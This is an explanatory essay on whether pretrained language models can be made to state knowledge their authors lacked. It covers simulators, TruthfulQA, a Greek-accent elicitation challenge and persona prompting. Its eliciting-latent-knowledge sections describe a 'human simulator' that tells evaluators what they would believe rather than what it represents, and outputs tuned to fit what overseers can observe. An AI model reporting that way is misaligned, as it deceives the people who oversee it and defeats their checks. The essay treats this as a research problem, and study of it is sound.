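# Whether a Pretrained Language Model Can Be Made to Reveal What Its Authors Did Not Know

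## What a text predictor learns, and what it could know that its authors did not

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their information by predicting text that people wrote. In the process, a model may pick up information that none of those people had. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a model asked for that information would state it or answer as a human writer would. The dispute is part of a wider problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge here means information that a model carries and uses internally but does not state in its answers.

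### Predicting text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", where a model might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and predicts again.

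Training resembles a game that Claude Shannon used to study how much information English contains. A player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each miss. A model makes such guesses over trillions of tokens. After each one, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network, to make the correct token more probable. A base model is a model that has had only this training.

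The score in the game is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a token given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit and a token given probability 1/8 has a loss of three. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, recall Shannon's result that the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The true probabilities here are those of the text, whether or not its claims are accurate. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish between learning facts and learning biases from the text. In two examples from Jurafsky and Martin, a model can learn some arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2", and it can learn that professors are men from many sentences that begin "The professor said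 that he".

A language model passes text through many layers of simple computing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how successive layers turn the data into more abstract features, which the model learns in training rather than being programmed with them. The model's activations are the values these units take for a given input. The training objective does not determine what the activations represent. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with research on how Claude predicts line breaks. The network tracks how many characters are already in the current line, using helical curves in a six-dimensional space. Writers do not put this count in the text, but the activations represent it because it helps predict the next token.

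The two common ways to steer a finished base model are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means giving the model a text to continue, and a question works as a prompt because answers tend to follow questions in the training text. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose, such as instructions paired with good responses. Commercial assistants go through several rounds of fine-tuning.

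### The ships' logs

In an invented example, a corpus holds the logs of several thousand ships. Harbour-masters give lemons to half the ships, chosen by lot, so the two halves do not differ in any other systematic way. Ten per cent of the crews with lemons fall sick, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Each log records one ship's stores and its crew's health, and nobody has ever compared the logs. The corpus also holds the log-keepers' replies to a questionnaire asking whether lemons keep a crew healthier. Ninety per cent of them wrote "no".

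When a model reaches the part of a ship's log that reports on the crew's health, its best prediction without using information about lemons is a 35 per cent chance of sickness for every ship. If it uses that information, it can predict 10 per cent for one half of the fleet and 60 per cent for the other.

| Ships | Crews that fall sick | Average loss in bits, ignoring lemons | Average loss in bits, using lemons |
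|---|---|---|---|
| With lemons | 10% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Without lemons | 60% | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| All | 35% | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Taking the lemons into account lowers the prediction loss by about 0.21 bits per ship, and training pushes the weights towards such reductions. A small network may still not learn the link between lemons and health, because it may be able to reduce its loss more elsewhere. But a model that predicts these logs as well as possible must represent that link in some form.

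When the same model predicts written replies to the questionnaire, the best available prediction gives "no" a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.47 bits. A model that gave 0.9 to "yes", the correct answer, would have an average loss of about 3.0 bits. The same training process therefore pushes the model towards using the information about lemons when it predicts sickness and towards "no" when it predicts opinions about lemons.

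Lemons do help, and the model's internals encode at least that a log with lemons in it goes on to record less sickness. The human-author answer, the one the likely writer of the text would give, usually agrees with both the truth and the model's internals, but here it is "no". Pretraining ties the model's own reply to the human-author answer. The arithmetic leaves open whether the network holds the link between lemons and sickness in a form that a question about lemons could reach, because the loss does not require the network to use any of the same machinery to predict the log and the answer.

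Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, pointed out this gap between predicting a mistake and making it. A good actress can predict and perform the errors of the person she plays without being equally prone to them herself. Yudkowsky also noted that much text records things its authors did not work out by thinking, such as experimental results or the day's news, so predicting it perfectly would take more than human ability. Readers fairly objected that this describes the training task and leaves open what a network trained on it becomes. The low loss available from the lemons shows what a very good predictor would have to track, but experiments are needed to find out whether an actual model does so.

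*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a question by collecting correct and incorrect answers, ranking them with a scoring rule, and calculating the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. An external rule may use only the probabilities that the model gives to words, while an internal rule may use its activations. The lemon question has one pair, the correct "yes" and the incorrect "no". The base model gives "no" the higher probability, so its knowledge is 0 by the external rule, but it would be 1 by an internal rule that ranked "yes" higher. The paper reports an average relative gap of 40 per cent in favour of the internal rule across three openly available models, though it tested them on questions whose answers people had already recorded, such as who wrote a book.

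### Unstated, scattered and unknown facts

That last qualification matters a good deal, because a fact can lie beyond a reader's knowledge in quite different ways.

An unstated fact is one that the author knew but did not write down. For example, a ship's captain who fears quarantine writes "all well" while half the crew is ill, but the log also shows short watches and a slow passage. Inferring the illness would help a good predictor, because the illness affects what the captain will write next week.

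A scattered fact is one whose pieces are spread over many authors, none of whom knew the whole. The effect of the lemons is an example. Every piece of it is stated plainly in the corpus, and someone with all the logs could put the pieces together in an afternoon.

An unknown fact is one that nobody knew when the text was written. In the world of the logs, one such fact is the existence of vitamin C, the substance in lemons that acts against scurvy. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) provides a real test case. It describes a model trained only on text from before 1931, whose writers could not have reported what happened in 1961, and examines how improbable later events were under the model.

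The line between scattered and unknown facts is blurry. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) recounts how astronomers inferred the existence and position of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle then saw the planet through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. Neptune's existence was unknown until somebody made that inference, though the records of Uranus already contained evidence of it. This case differs from the lemons because the inference is longer and requires someone to think of a planet in the first place.

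A bound in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) helps show why the difference matters. Each statement absent from a model's training data has some probability of being true, given that data. The expected share of the model's output that consists of true but absent statements is at most the highest of these probabilities. If true statements are exponentially rare among possible ones, and a further regularity condition holds, this limit falls to roughly e^−m, where m measures the rarity. That low limit applies to a fact that left only faint traces in the data, but not to the lemon example, because the logs together make it nearly certain that crews with lemons stay healthier, even if no log contains that sentence.

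So success with one kind of fact is weak evidence of success with the next. A method that brings out unstated facts can rely on other authors in the corpus who stated similar facts, such as the honest captains who wrote that their crews were ill. A scattered fact may have no such author, and the model would then have to answer from its own tally. With an unknown fact, it is often unclear whether the model has anything to reveal, so when an answer is wrong, the model may lack the fact or the method may have failed to bring it out. Nearly all experiments use questions with known answers, because the experimenters need to mark the responses.

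### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation gets a model to state or use what it already knows, while teaching puts something new into it. Fine-tuning can do either, and a higher test score doesn't show which happened. If the fine-tuning examples state that lemons keep crews healthy, the model will say so afterwards, but its answer is no evidence of what it knew before. If the examples are all about other subjects and the model's answer about lemons still changes from "no" to "yes", elicitation is the better explanation.

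*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) separates elicitation from creation by what a model can practically produce. Some behaviours are common, some are rare but turn up under repeated sampling, and others need a chain of improbable steps that ordinary sampling will not complete. Training that makes a rare behaviour common counts as elicitation, and training that brings an unreachable one within reach counts as creation. This works well for skills but less well for facts, because the definition doesn't require the model to have grounds for its answer. The base model in the example answers "yes" one time in ten, because one log-keeper in ten does. Training it to answer "yes" nine times in ten would count as elicitation, but so would making any other minority opinion common, whether true or false.

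Donoway and colleagues measure instead how much information the training examples had to supply. Their quantity, excess description length, is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th example just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. It counts the bits that the model absorbed from the examples and can use elsewhere. Random labels give a value near zero, since nothing in them carries over. A task made up of many separate pieces needs examples of each, and the bits absorbed per example rise as the training set nears full coverage.

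Elicitation can take far less information. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might properly reply "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2", and one example is enough to show which kind of reply the user wants. An example that fits only one of m candidate rules removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule. Donoway and colleagues offer these toy calculations as illustrations of learning in general, but the calculations explain why a few examples might be enough to change how a model answers a very wide range of questions. For the ships, the two obvious candidate rules are "write what a log-keeper would write" and "report what the records show", and choosing between them takes one bit.

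### Why people cannot simply supply the answers

That single bit has to come from an example on which the two rules disagree, labeled with the correct answer. If the trainers know the correct answer, they can provide such an example. But on the lemon question they may well share the log-keepers' opinion. They would then mark "yes" as a mistake and train the model to give the wrong answer.

Christiano and colleagues build their problem around this difficulty. They imagine a system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the predictor must account for the tampering to predict the image correctly, but people watching the video see the diamond safely on its pedestal, so they cannot reliably label whether it is still there. Friedl and colleagues state formally that training feedback cannot depend directly on anything the developers do not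 observe. More data may not help. In one of their examples, a drone streams its laser scans to its operator, who receives everything the drone receives but cannot interpret it.

Trainers can instead train the model on questions whose answers they know, and hope that it generalizes. But two very different models would pass that training. A direct translator reports what it internally represents as true, while a human simulator predicts what the human evaluator would believe. Both will say that a crew without water falls sick. Asked about lemons, the direct translator answers "yes" and the human simulator "no". The trainers had no correct label for that question, so they cannot tell from the training results which model they have. This problem matters more as models become more capable, because a model that knows more than its users is most useful, and most in need of checking, on questions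 whose answers they cannot grade.

Researchers have drawn four conclusions from this. Some hold that a base model, however one prompts or lightly tunes it, will say only what some human author would say. It would then answer the lemon question "no", like a log-keeper, or at best "yes", like a dissenter who happened to be right. Others think a well-chosen prompt can do better by setting up a text whose most probable continuation is the true answer. A third group uses light fine-tuning to direct a model to what it already knows; *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) takes this approach for tasks on which pretrained models far outperform people. A fourth group thinks the knowledge must be read from the model's activations rather than its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) states the hypothesis behind this view, that a model's internal features may track the truth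 while its outputs fit whatever the evaluator can observe.

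## The view that a predictor says only what a human author would say

The case for this view starts from the training score. Let p be the true probability distribution over what comes next in a text, and q the distribution that a model produces. The model's expected log loss is

H(p) + D(p‖q),

where the entropy H(p) is the uncertainty that no predictor can remove, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is the extra loss from predicting q instead of p. D is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So every departure from the true distribution of text has a cost, and that includes departures towards the truth about the world. On the lemon questionnaire, a model that gave "yes" and "no" equal probability would lose an extra 0.53 bits per reply, and one that strongly favoured the correct "yes" would lose an extra 2.5.

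The rest of the argument concerns where p comes from. People write from what is in their heads. The probability of a piece of text y after a context c is therefore a sum over the states of mind k that the author might be in:

p(y | c) = Σₖ p(k | c) · p(y | c, k).

A fact the author lacked makes no difference to the second factor. It can matter only through the first, by helping the predictor infer the author's state. For example, scurvy makes people tired, and a tired log-keeper may write shorter entries. A superb predictor might infer that the crew's food lacks some substance and use this to predict short entries in the tenth week at sea. But it wouldn't output a description of the substance, because no log-keeper would write one. Similarly, when the captain writes "all well" during an outbreak, a predictor that has inferred the outbreak still predicts those words.

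A better predictor is therefore better at reproducing its authors' errors. Suppose a small model hasn't learned what log-keepers think about lemons, so it answers "yes" and "no" equally often and is right half the time. A larger model that has learned their opinions is right one time in ten.

### Simulators and characters

Versions of this argument circulated on AI safety forums after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, when people were asking whether some future "GPT-N" could help with AI alignment research. In one early exchange, a sceptic reasoned that such models learn to predict what a human would say, so they won't solve a problem that people can't solve with about as much thought as goes into an average piece of writing.

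Another participant agreed that the model's output is limited in this way, but not that its knowledge is. They imagined a predictor that simulates the whole universe, atom by atom, at the moment when a person sits down to write. It would contain every fact there is but print only what that person wrote. A more realistic predictor might likewise use facts that nobody has noticed as intermediate steps in predicting text that contains only familiar ones. In a separate discussion, somebody considered asking GPT-N to write as a superintelligent machine, and expected it to write as a human pretending to be one, since humans wrote all its examples.

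The forum post *asot thoughts on gpt n* states this view most bluntly. It argues that even if GPT-N understands more physics than the smartest human, the model "will never report this understanding", because a human author would be unlikely to write it.

Much of the vocabulary that people now use for this comes from a September 2022 essay by the writer janus, which Scott Alexander later summarised on Astral Codex Ten. Janus calls the network a simulator because it produces text according to learned regularities, much as physics produces events according to physical law. The people who seem to speak in the text are characters, and the network can simulate a romance novelist or Darth Vader equally well. Janus points out that nobody treats a student's failed exam as evidence of a limit in the laws of physics, although those laws governed every movement of the pen. Likewise, a wrong answer from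 a language model shows what one character would write and is poor evidence about what the network has learned.

This distinction removes an apparent contradiction in the claim that a model knows something but won't state it. The network may represent the link between lemons and health, while the character answering the questionnaire is a log-keeper who thinks lemons are useless. In that case, the character's answer involves no lying or concealment.

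Alexander extends the account to assistants such as ChatGPT. Human raters rewarded ChatGPT for helpful, harmless and honest answers, and in Alexander's reading it is still a simulator but now plays a single character, the assistant. It correctly describes itself as a machine learning model because the raters rewarded that answer, and it would claim to be Darth Vader if they had rewarded that instead. If Alexander is right, a true answer from an assistant does not establish that the answer reflects what the network represents, and fine-tuning replaces one human-like author with another.

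The people who talk this way disagree about how capable a character can be. According to *asot thoughts on gpt n*, a character can be at most roughly as smart as the smartest human in the training text. Janus thinks there is no such limit, because a network that has learned general rules for how texts unfold can apply them to situations and characters that never occurred in its data, just as a physics simulation can run experiments that nobody has performed. The loss argument does not settle this, because it determines the best prediction only for text that people actually produce, and none of that text was written by an invented genius.

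### TruthfulQA

If better predictors are better at reproducing errors, larger models should repeat common errors more often. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests this with 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The questions are designed to provoke imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have high likelihood on the model's training distribution. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror.

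The researchers wrote TruthfulQA's questions in two rounds, with the largest GPT-3 model as their target. In the first round they drafted questions that some people would get wrong and threw out those that the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. They scored informativeness separately, since a model could otherwise get full marks by refusing every question.

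A human participant with internet access truthfully answered 94 per cent of the questions in a sample. The best model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58 per cent. Only 21 per cent of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the human's.

Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck.

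That example also shows a weakness in the result. The small model's answer passed partly because it didn't address the question, and larger models were consistently more informative. Some of the decline could therefore come from large models giving definite answers more often. But Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which vague answers weren't possible, and found the same downward trend, with no model doing significantly better than guessing.

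Odd wording in the questions might instead have caused the models' errors. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, turning it into ordinary trivia with the same grammar. Larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse on the original questions, even though nobody had used those models to select the questions. These results make imitation the best explanation for much of the 2021 result, though the researchers inferred what was likely in the training text rather than measuring it.

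The decline with size has since gone away. In January 2025, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's makers, reported that the highest scores now often belonged to the most capable models, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Fine-tuning accounts for part of this, since base models still scored substantially below chat models of the same general capability. But truthfulness also seemed to rise with size among base models, although it was unclear whether this held when models write their own answers.

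In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) studied the reversal in 63 base models from 16 families by comparing their scores on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. In the Pythia family, eight models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the two scores correlated at −0.989, so models that were better at continuing passages were generally worse at avoiding falsehoods. Among larger models from several other families, the two scores rose together. The turning point varied from about 120 million parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and some families trained on carefully selected data showed no decline at any size. Some of these families have only three or four models, so the individual turning points are rough. Amin credits data selection for much of the improvement, but acknowledges that comparing two generations of Qwen models can't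 separate its effect from those of other changes in training.

These results probably don't refute the loss argument, which predicts that a model will approach its training text, whatever the text contains. If a corpus has more debunkings of the mirror superstition than repetitions of it, a better predictor will give the true answer more often. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, so later corpora may include its questions along with the correct answers. But the benchmark is a weaker test of the view than it looked in 2021, because both falling and rising scores fit the view unless somebody measures how often each answer appears in the training text.

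Later scores also need careful interpretation because it is possible to do well on some versions of the test without reading the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The test's makers responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which suggests that they had not been relying on this shortcut.

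The new version can also be partly solved without the questions. In September 2026 the audit *judging by the cover* scored 68.9 per cent on it using six surface features, such as length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. A quarter of the true answers open with one, compared with 6 per cent of the false answers. When the audit cut the set from 790 pairs to 476 to remove most of this signal, the ranking of 14 open-weight models stayed nearly the same, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves.

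Asking a model to write its answers avoids showing it the correct option. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek-R1 model with only 8 billion parameters answered 70 per cent of the questions truthfully in writing. The prompt stressed truthfulness, and another model judged the answers. The same model got 4 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, so a model can evidently avoid many popular misconceptions without knowing a lot of facts.

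Every answer in TruthfulQA was public knowledge when Lin and colleagues wrote it down, usually with a source such as Wikipedia. The benchmark tests whether models repeat errors that other people had already corrected, so it is weak evidence about whether models can reveal facts that no author knew.

### The Ancient Greek challenge

A more recent case shows a capable model failing to use an ability it demonstrably had. In April 2026 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who had just started learning Ancient Greek, was using Claude Opus 4.6 to write out answers to textbook exercises. In an early fill-in-the-blank exercise, the model chose suitable words but got some of the accents wrong.

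Greek accents depend on neighbouring words. An acute accent on a word's last vowel normally becomes a grave when another word follows. Before ἐστιν ("is"), νῆσος ("island") gains a second accent and becomes νῆσός, but λόγος ("word") does not change and the verb becomes ἐστίν. Opus 4.6 made some of these changes and missed others.

Filan had good evidence that Opus 4.6 could apply the rules. When Filan translated the passage into English and asked the model to translate it back into Greek, it got every accent right. The model could also correct the exercise after several hints, but only someone who knew the rules would have known what to hint at and when to stop.

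So Filan publicly challenged people who knew no Greek to get Opus 4.6 to complete the exercise correctly. Entrants could give the model any number of Greek textbooks, but not the answer. The challenge imitates a hard form of the alignment problem, in which a user wants a model to do work that the user can't check. Filan later added a prize of $100 and a textbook.

Of a little over 20 submissions, none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. People typically asked the model to look for its own mistakes, or generated many attempts and had it choose the best. Filan's impression was that these methods did worse on average than just giving the model the exercise with extended reasoning on. One attempt that used about $100 of computing on a team of agents with a separate review stage also failed. The model almost never identified accents as something to check, and for some words no attempt contained the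 correct form, so choosing among attempts could not produce it. One entrant eventually got a correct run from Opus 4.6, but only after learning the answer.

Filan thinks that translating the passage into English and back would have had a decent chance of working, and apparently nobody tried it. It would have been hard to know beforehand that this would beat the other approaches.

Just over a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Filan's first try failed because reasoning was off by mistake. With reasoning on, the new model solved the exercise in one attempt. Filan suspected that the improvement came from a mix of greater general ability and a new way of splitting Greek text into tokens. But a reader compared the old and new models' tokens and found that the models split the Greek words the same way and differed mainly in how they treated the blanks.

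Filan's guess about why Opus 4.6 failed fits the simulator account well. Perhaps the exercise put the model in the role of an English speaker learning Greek, who would find these accents hard, while the translation request put it in the role of someone writing Greek. Nobody has tested this, and Filan wasn't sure how to. A reasonable start would be to keep the exercise fixed, vary only who is supposed to be completing it, and count the accent errors.

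There are other explanations. The most natural author of a completed exercise might be the person who wrote the answer key, and that person would get the accents right. Or the model may have taken the instruction literally and copied words from the list without adapting them. Filan's reply to this second explanation was that the textbook elsewhere expects students to change word forms, and that the model did adapt some accents.

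Whatever the cause, this case differs from the lemons because Opus 4.6 is a tuned assistant rather than a pure text predictor, and because the accent rules are human knowledge that any good grammar sets out in full. The challenge shows that a model can have a skill that an ordinary request doesn't bring out, and that people who can't judge the result may struggle to find a request that does. It isn't evidence that a model has a fact that no author had.

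### How far the argument reaches

The loss argument is sound for a perfect predictor that continues ordinary text. Actual models are imperfect, and training corrects only the errors that increase the loss. Suppose a model wrongly favors "yes" on the lemon question, which adds 2.5 bits of loss per reply. If the question occurs ten thousand times in the corpus, the error adds 25,000 bits in total, and training will probably remove it. If the question occurs once, the error may remain because using the network's capacity elsewhere reduces the loss more. If the question never occurs, the training loss doesn't directly constrain the answer, which depends on how the network generalizes from the rest of the corpus. A defender of the view can reply that people wrote all the other answers too, so the natural generalization is another answer by a person. That's plausible, but it is a conjecture about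 neural networks and doesn't follow from the mathematics of the loss.

In reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano agreed that a predictor could become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he argued that the loss alone does not determine whether the model's most useful thinking happens before it predicts human writing or through that prediction. If the thinking happens before, a network might infer that lemons prevent sickness and only then convert this into a log-keeper's "no". Some other method could then recover the original conclusion from inside the network. If the thinking happens through the prediction, the network reaches conclusions only by producing the reasoning that people would write, and there may be nothing further to find.

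Even a perfect predictor can reveal more than its authors knew if somebody looks at many outputs together. For example, a researcher could write two copies of the beginning of a ship's log, one with lemons in the stores and one without, and have the model continue each copy a hundred times. About 10 of the crews with lemons would fall sick, and about 60 of the crews without them. Each log would read as though an ordinary log-keeper wrote it, and none would mention that lemons help, but anyone who counted the sick crews would learn something that no log-keeper knew. This method wouldn't produce the name of a vitamin, because it only works for patterns in things that people routinely record.

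The argument also assumes a particular way of using the model. An unusual prompt may make a better-informed author more likely. Fine-tuning replaces the target for which the log-keeper's answer was optimal, although the new target may be an answer that the trainers would believe, as with the human simulator. Even *asot thoughts on gpt n* allows that further prompting or fine-tuning might elicit the latent knowledge, and leaves open how hard that would be. The argument also does not limit what somebody could find by examining the network directly. The imaginary predictor that simulates the universe atom by atom would print only the log-keeper's "no", but anyone able to inspect the simulation would find vitamin C in the lemons.

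## The view that the right prompt can draw out more

People who put more hope in prompting accept most of the loss argument, including the claim that a model continues a text as its likely author would. But a prompt is evidence about who that author is, so the person writing the prompt has some control over whose answer the model gives.

### A mixture of authors

Let c be the prompt, x the continuation and a a possible author. The probability of the continuation is

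p(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) · p(x | a, c).

This is the earlier sum over states of mind, with whole authors replacing the states. The first factor is each author's share of the mixture, given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that share is proportional to p(a) · p(c | a), which is how common the author is in the training text times how likely that author is to have written the prompt. The second factor is how likely each author is to write x.

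On the lemon questionnaire, 10 per cent of the replies are "yes". Suppose a tenth of the log-keepers are careful surgeons, who answer "yes" 80 per cent of the time. They supply 8 of the 10 "yes" replies in every hundred, so the other log-keepers answer "yes" only about 2 per cent of the time. A prompt that opens with a page of neat case notes might raise the surgeons' share from 0.1 to 0.7. The probability of "yes" then becomes

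0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.57,

and the model's most likely answer is the right one, although nothing in the network has changed. For this to happen, the case notes must be 21 times as likely to come from a surgeon as from anybody else, which isn't much to ask of a whole page.

But no prompt of this kind can raise "yes" above 0.80, the rate among the best-informed authors. If no author ever says "yes", every term in the sum is zero, and the sum stays at zero however the shares change. The prompt also selects authors by how they write rather than by whether they are right, so if the surgeons had all studied the same mistaken textbook, the case notes would make the answer worse.

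A prompt for a scattered fact must therefore describe an author who never existed, such as a surgeon who has read every log. Cleo Nardo, following janus, allows for such authors in the forum essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. A network that has learned how surgeons write, and separately what the logs show, might combine the two. It might equally produce a surgeon who has read more but holds the usual opinions. We can't tell which from the formula or from the loss argument.

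### The truthful persona

In practice, nobody can list the authors in a training corpus or say which are reliable on which subjects. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model partly sorts them by reliability itself. No source is right about everything, but accurate sources may resemble one another, for instance by writing formally and agreeing on certain facts. A model could group them into a truthful persona, a kind of author who tends to be right, and predict that the group will be as accurate on other subjects.

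Joshi and colleagues first tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, using the misconception questions of TruthfulQA. They trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful before it began writing. The best probe had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of about 65 per cent, only modestly better than guessing. They took this as a sign that the model infers a persona from the question, but noted that the probe could instead be detecting false assumptions in some of the questions.

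Next they fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of answers rated truthful rose from 39 to 74 per cent according to an automated judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent according to human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers cut the automated figure to 10 per cent, and fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary trivia gave no improvement. The training and test questions had no facts in common, so the model can't have learned the test answers from the fine-tuning. On a second set of 83 misconceptions, though, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error. Part of Alpaca's larger gain on TruthfulQA may have come from learning that "no" is often the right answer there.

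In the more informative experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each equation carried the name of the agent who wrote it. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, so one agent might combine 3 and 2 to get 5 while another got 1. In one version of the data, some agents were truthful about nearly every operation and others about hardly any. In the other, each agent was right about some operations and wrong about the rest, with little overlap between agents. Both versions included an agent who was truthful about three operations and whose equations never used the fourth.

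The network trained on data where truthful agents formed a group predicted true answers from this agent on the fourth operation. The other network predicted false ones, because the most similar agent in its data was wrong about that operation. Both networks had seen true answers to the fourth operation, but only the first network's data gave grounds for connecting them with this agent.

Probes on the first network could recover the true answer at least 92 per cent of the time and the false answer at least 79 per cent of the time, whichever agent was supposed to be writing. They did much worse on the answer to an unrelated operation, so the network seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the agent. If large models do the same, a prompt only has to change which answer is selected. But both answers were in the training text, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge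 that their hypothesis predicts no generalization to subjects on which the text contains no true statements. The persona could therefore help with the lemons if a few surgeons had written "yes", but there is no reason to expect it to produce that answer if nobody had.

A later experiment removed the names and the style. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small networks on pairs of claims, such as a country's capital followed by a person's nationality, in which both claims were correct or both were random. A network can predict the second claim better if it works out from the first which kind of pair it is in. With many possible answers, the saving approaches

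H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per pair, where ρ is the share of correct pairs. That is a full bit when half the pairs are correct and only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. Even at 99 per cent, a one-layer network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training and then, after about 7,500, began to represent true and false pairs differently.

Something similar happens in a full-sized model. Ravfogel and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the model assigned the correct word less than a quarter of the probability it assigned after two true ones.

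It is less clear that training on ordinary text rewards a model for tracking truth in this way. As evidence that falsehoods cluster, the paper reports that two events in the same news article are both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events the article itself reports as not having happened, so it doesn't count the article's mistakes.

The problem is worse for the lemons, because the "true" answer in these experiments is the one that appears most often in the training data, and the most common answer on the questionnaire is "no". A model that represented truth in this way would class "lemons keep crews healthy" as false. A prompt full of other true statements could then make "no" more likely.

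### Experts, settled disputes and later dates

If the ordinary authors didn't know a fact, the obvious approach is to write a prompt that describes somebody who would. The crudest method is to praise that person. In Nardo's example, a prompt introduces Alice as a smart, honest assistant with an encyclopaedia to hand. This usually works better than the bare question, because people described that way in text tend to answer correctly. Describing Jane, who has an IQ of 9000 and an infinitely powerful computer, works less well. Characters like her appear in bad science fiction rather than in reliable writing, and they often make stupid mistakes because the plot requires it.

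The same thing can happen on the ships. Say surgeons outnumber quacks ten to one, but a quack is fifty times as likely to call himself the wisest physician alive. A prompt with that phrase makes the odds five to one that a quack is writing. Adding that the description is completely true doesn't help much, since the same suspect author would be making that claim. Nardo argues this from how people write and doesn't measure it, but the logic follows directly from the mixture formula.

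*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest analysis of such prompts. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a camera will show, with the camera standing for the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt is then an observation conditional, which establishes that certain words have appeared but not that they are true. The model has to infer what sort of world most probably produced them.

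Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists, which is a fair guess at what an article with that title would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, the model wrote a report presented as a full solution. They point out that the model had only predicted a text that makes this claim, which may not be its best attempt at a solution.

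Describing a dispute as settled has the same problem. In a forum discussion, somebody wrote a prompt in which experts had disagreed about whether safe superhuman AI was possible until a paper by Smith and Jones convinced practically everyone. The prompt stopped just before the description of their method. The model suggested building a second superhuman AI to control the first. The person who wrote the prompt had already noticed that it calls for the proposal most likely to convince people, so a good predictor will supply a wrong proposal if that is more convincing than the right one. They thought the approach would work better for questions whose answers people could check, but it is most needed for questions whose answers they can't.

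The training data contains only text from the past, so dating a prompt in the future may not draw out the greater knowledge that later authors will have. Any page in the data dated 2050 is almost certainly fiction, a joke or a forecast. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that 2023 models wrote such pages as a person of the present would imagine them. In an informal test, one model often judged news articles dated after 2022 inauthentic, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The evidence is weak, since the model rejected some articles dated 2050 but accepted them dated 2100, and did not flag snow in New York in July as an error.

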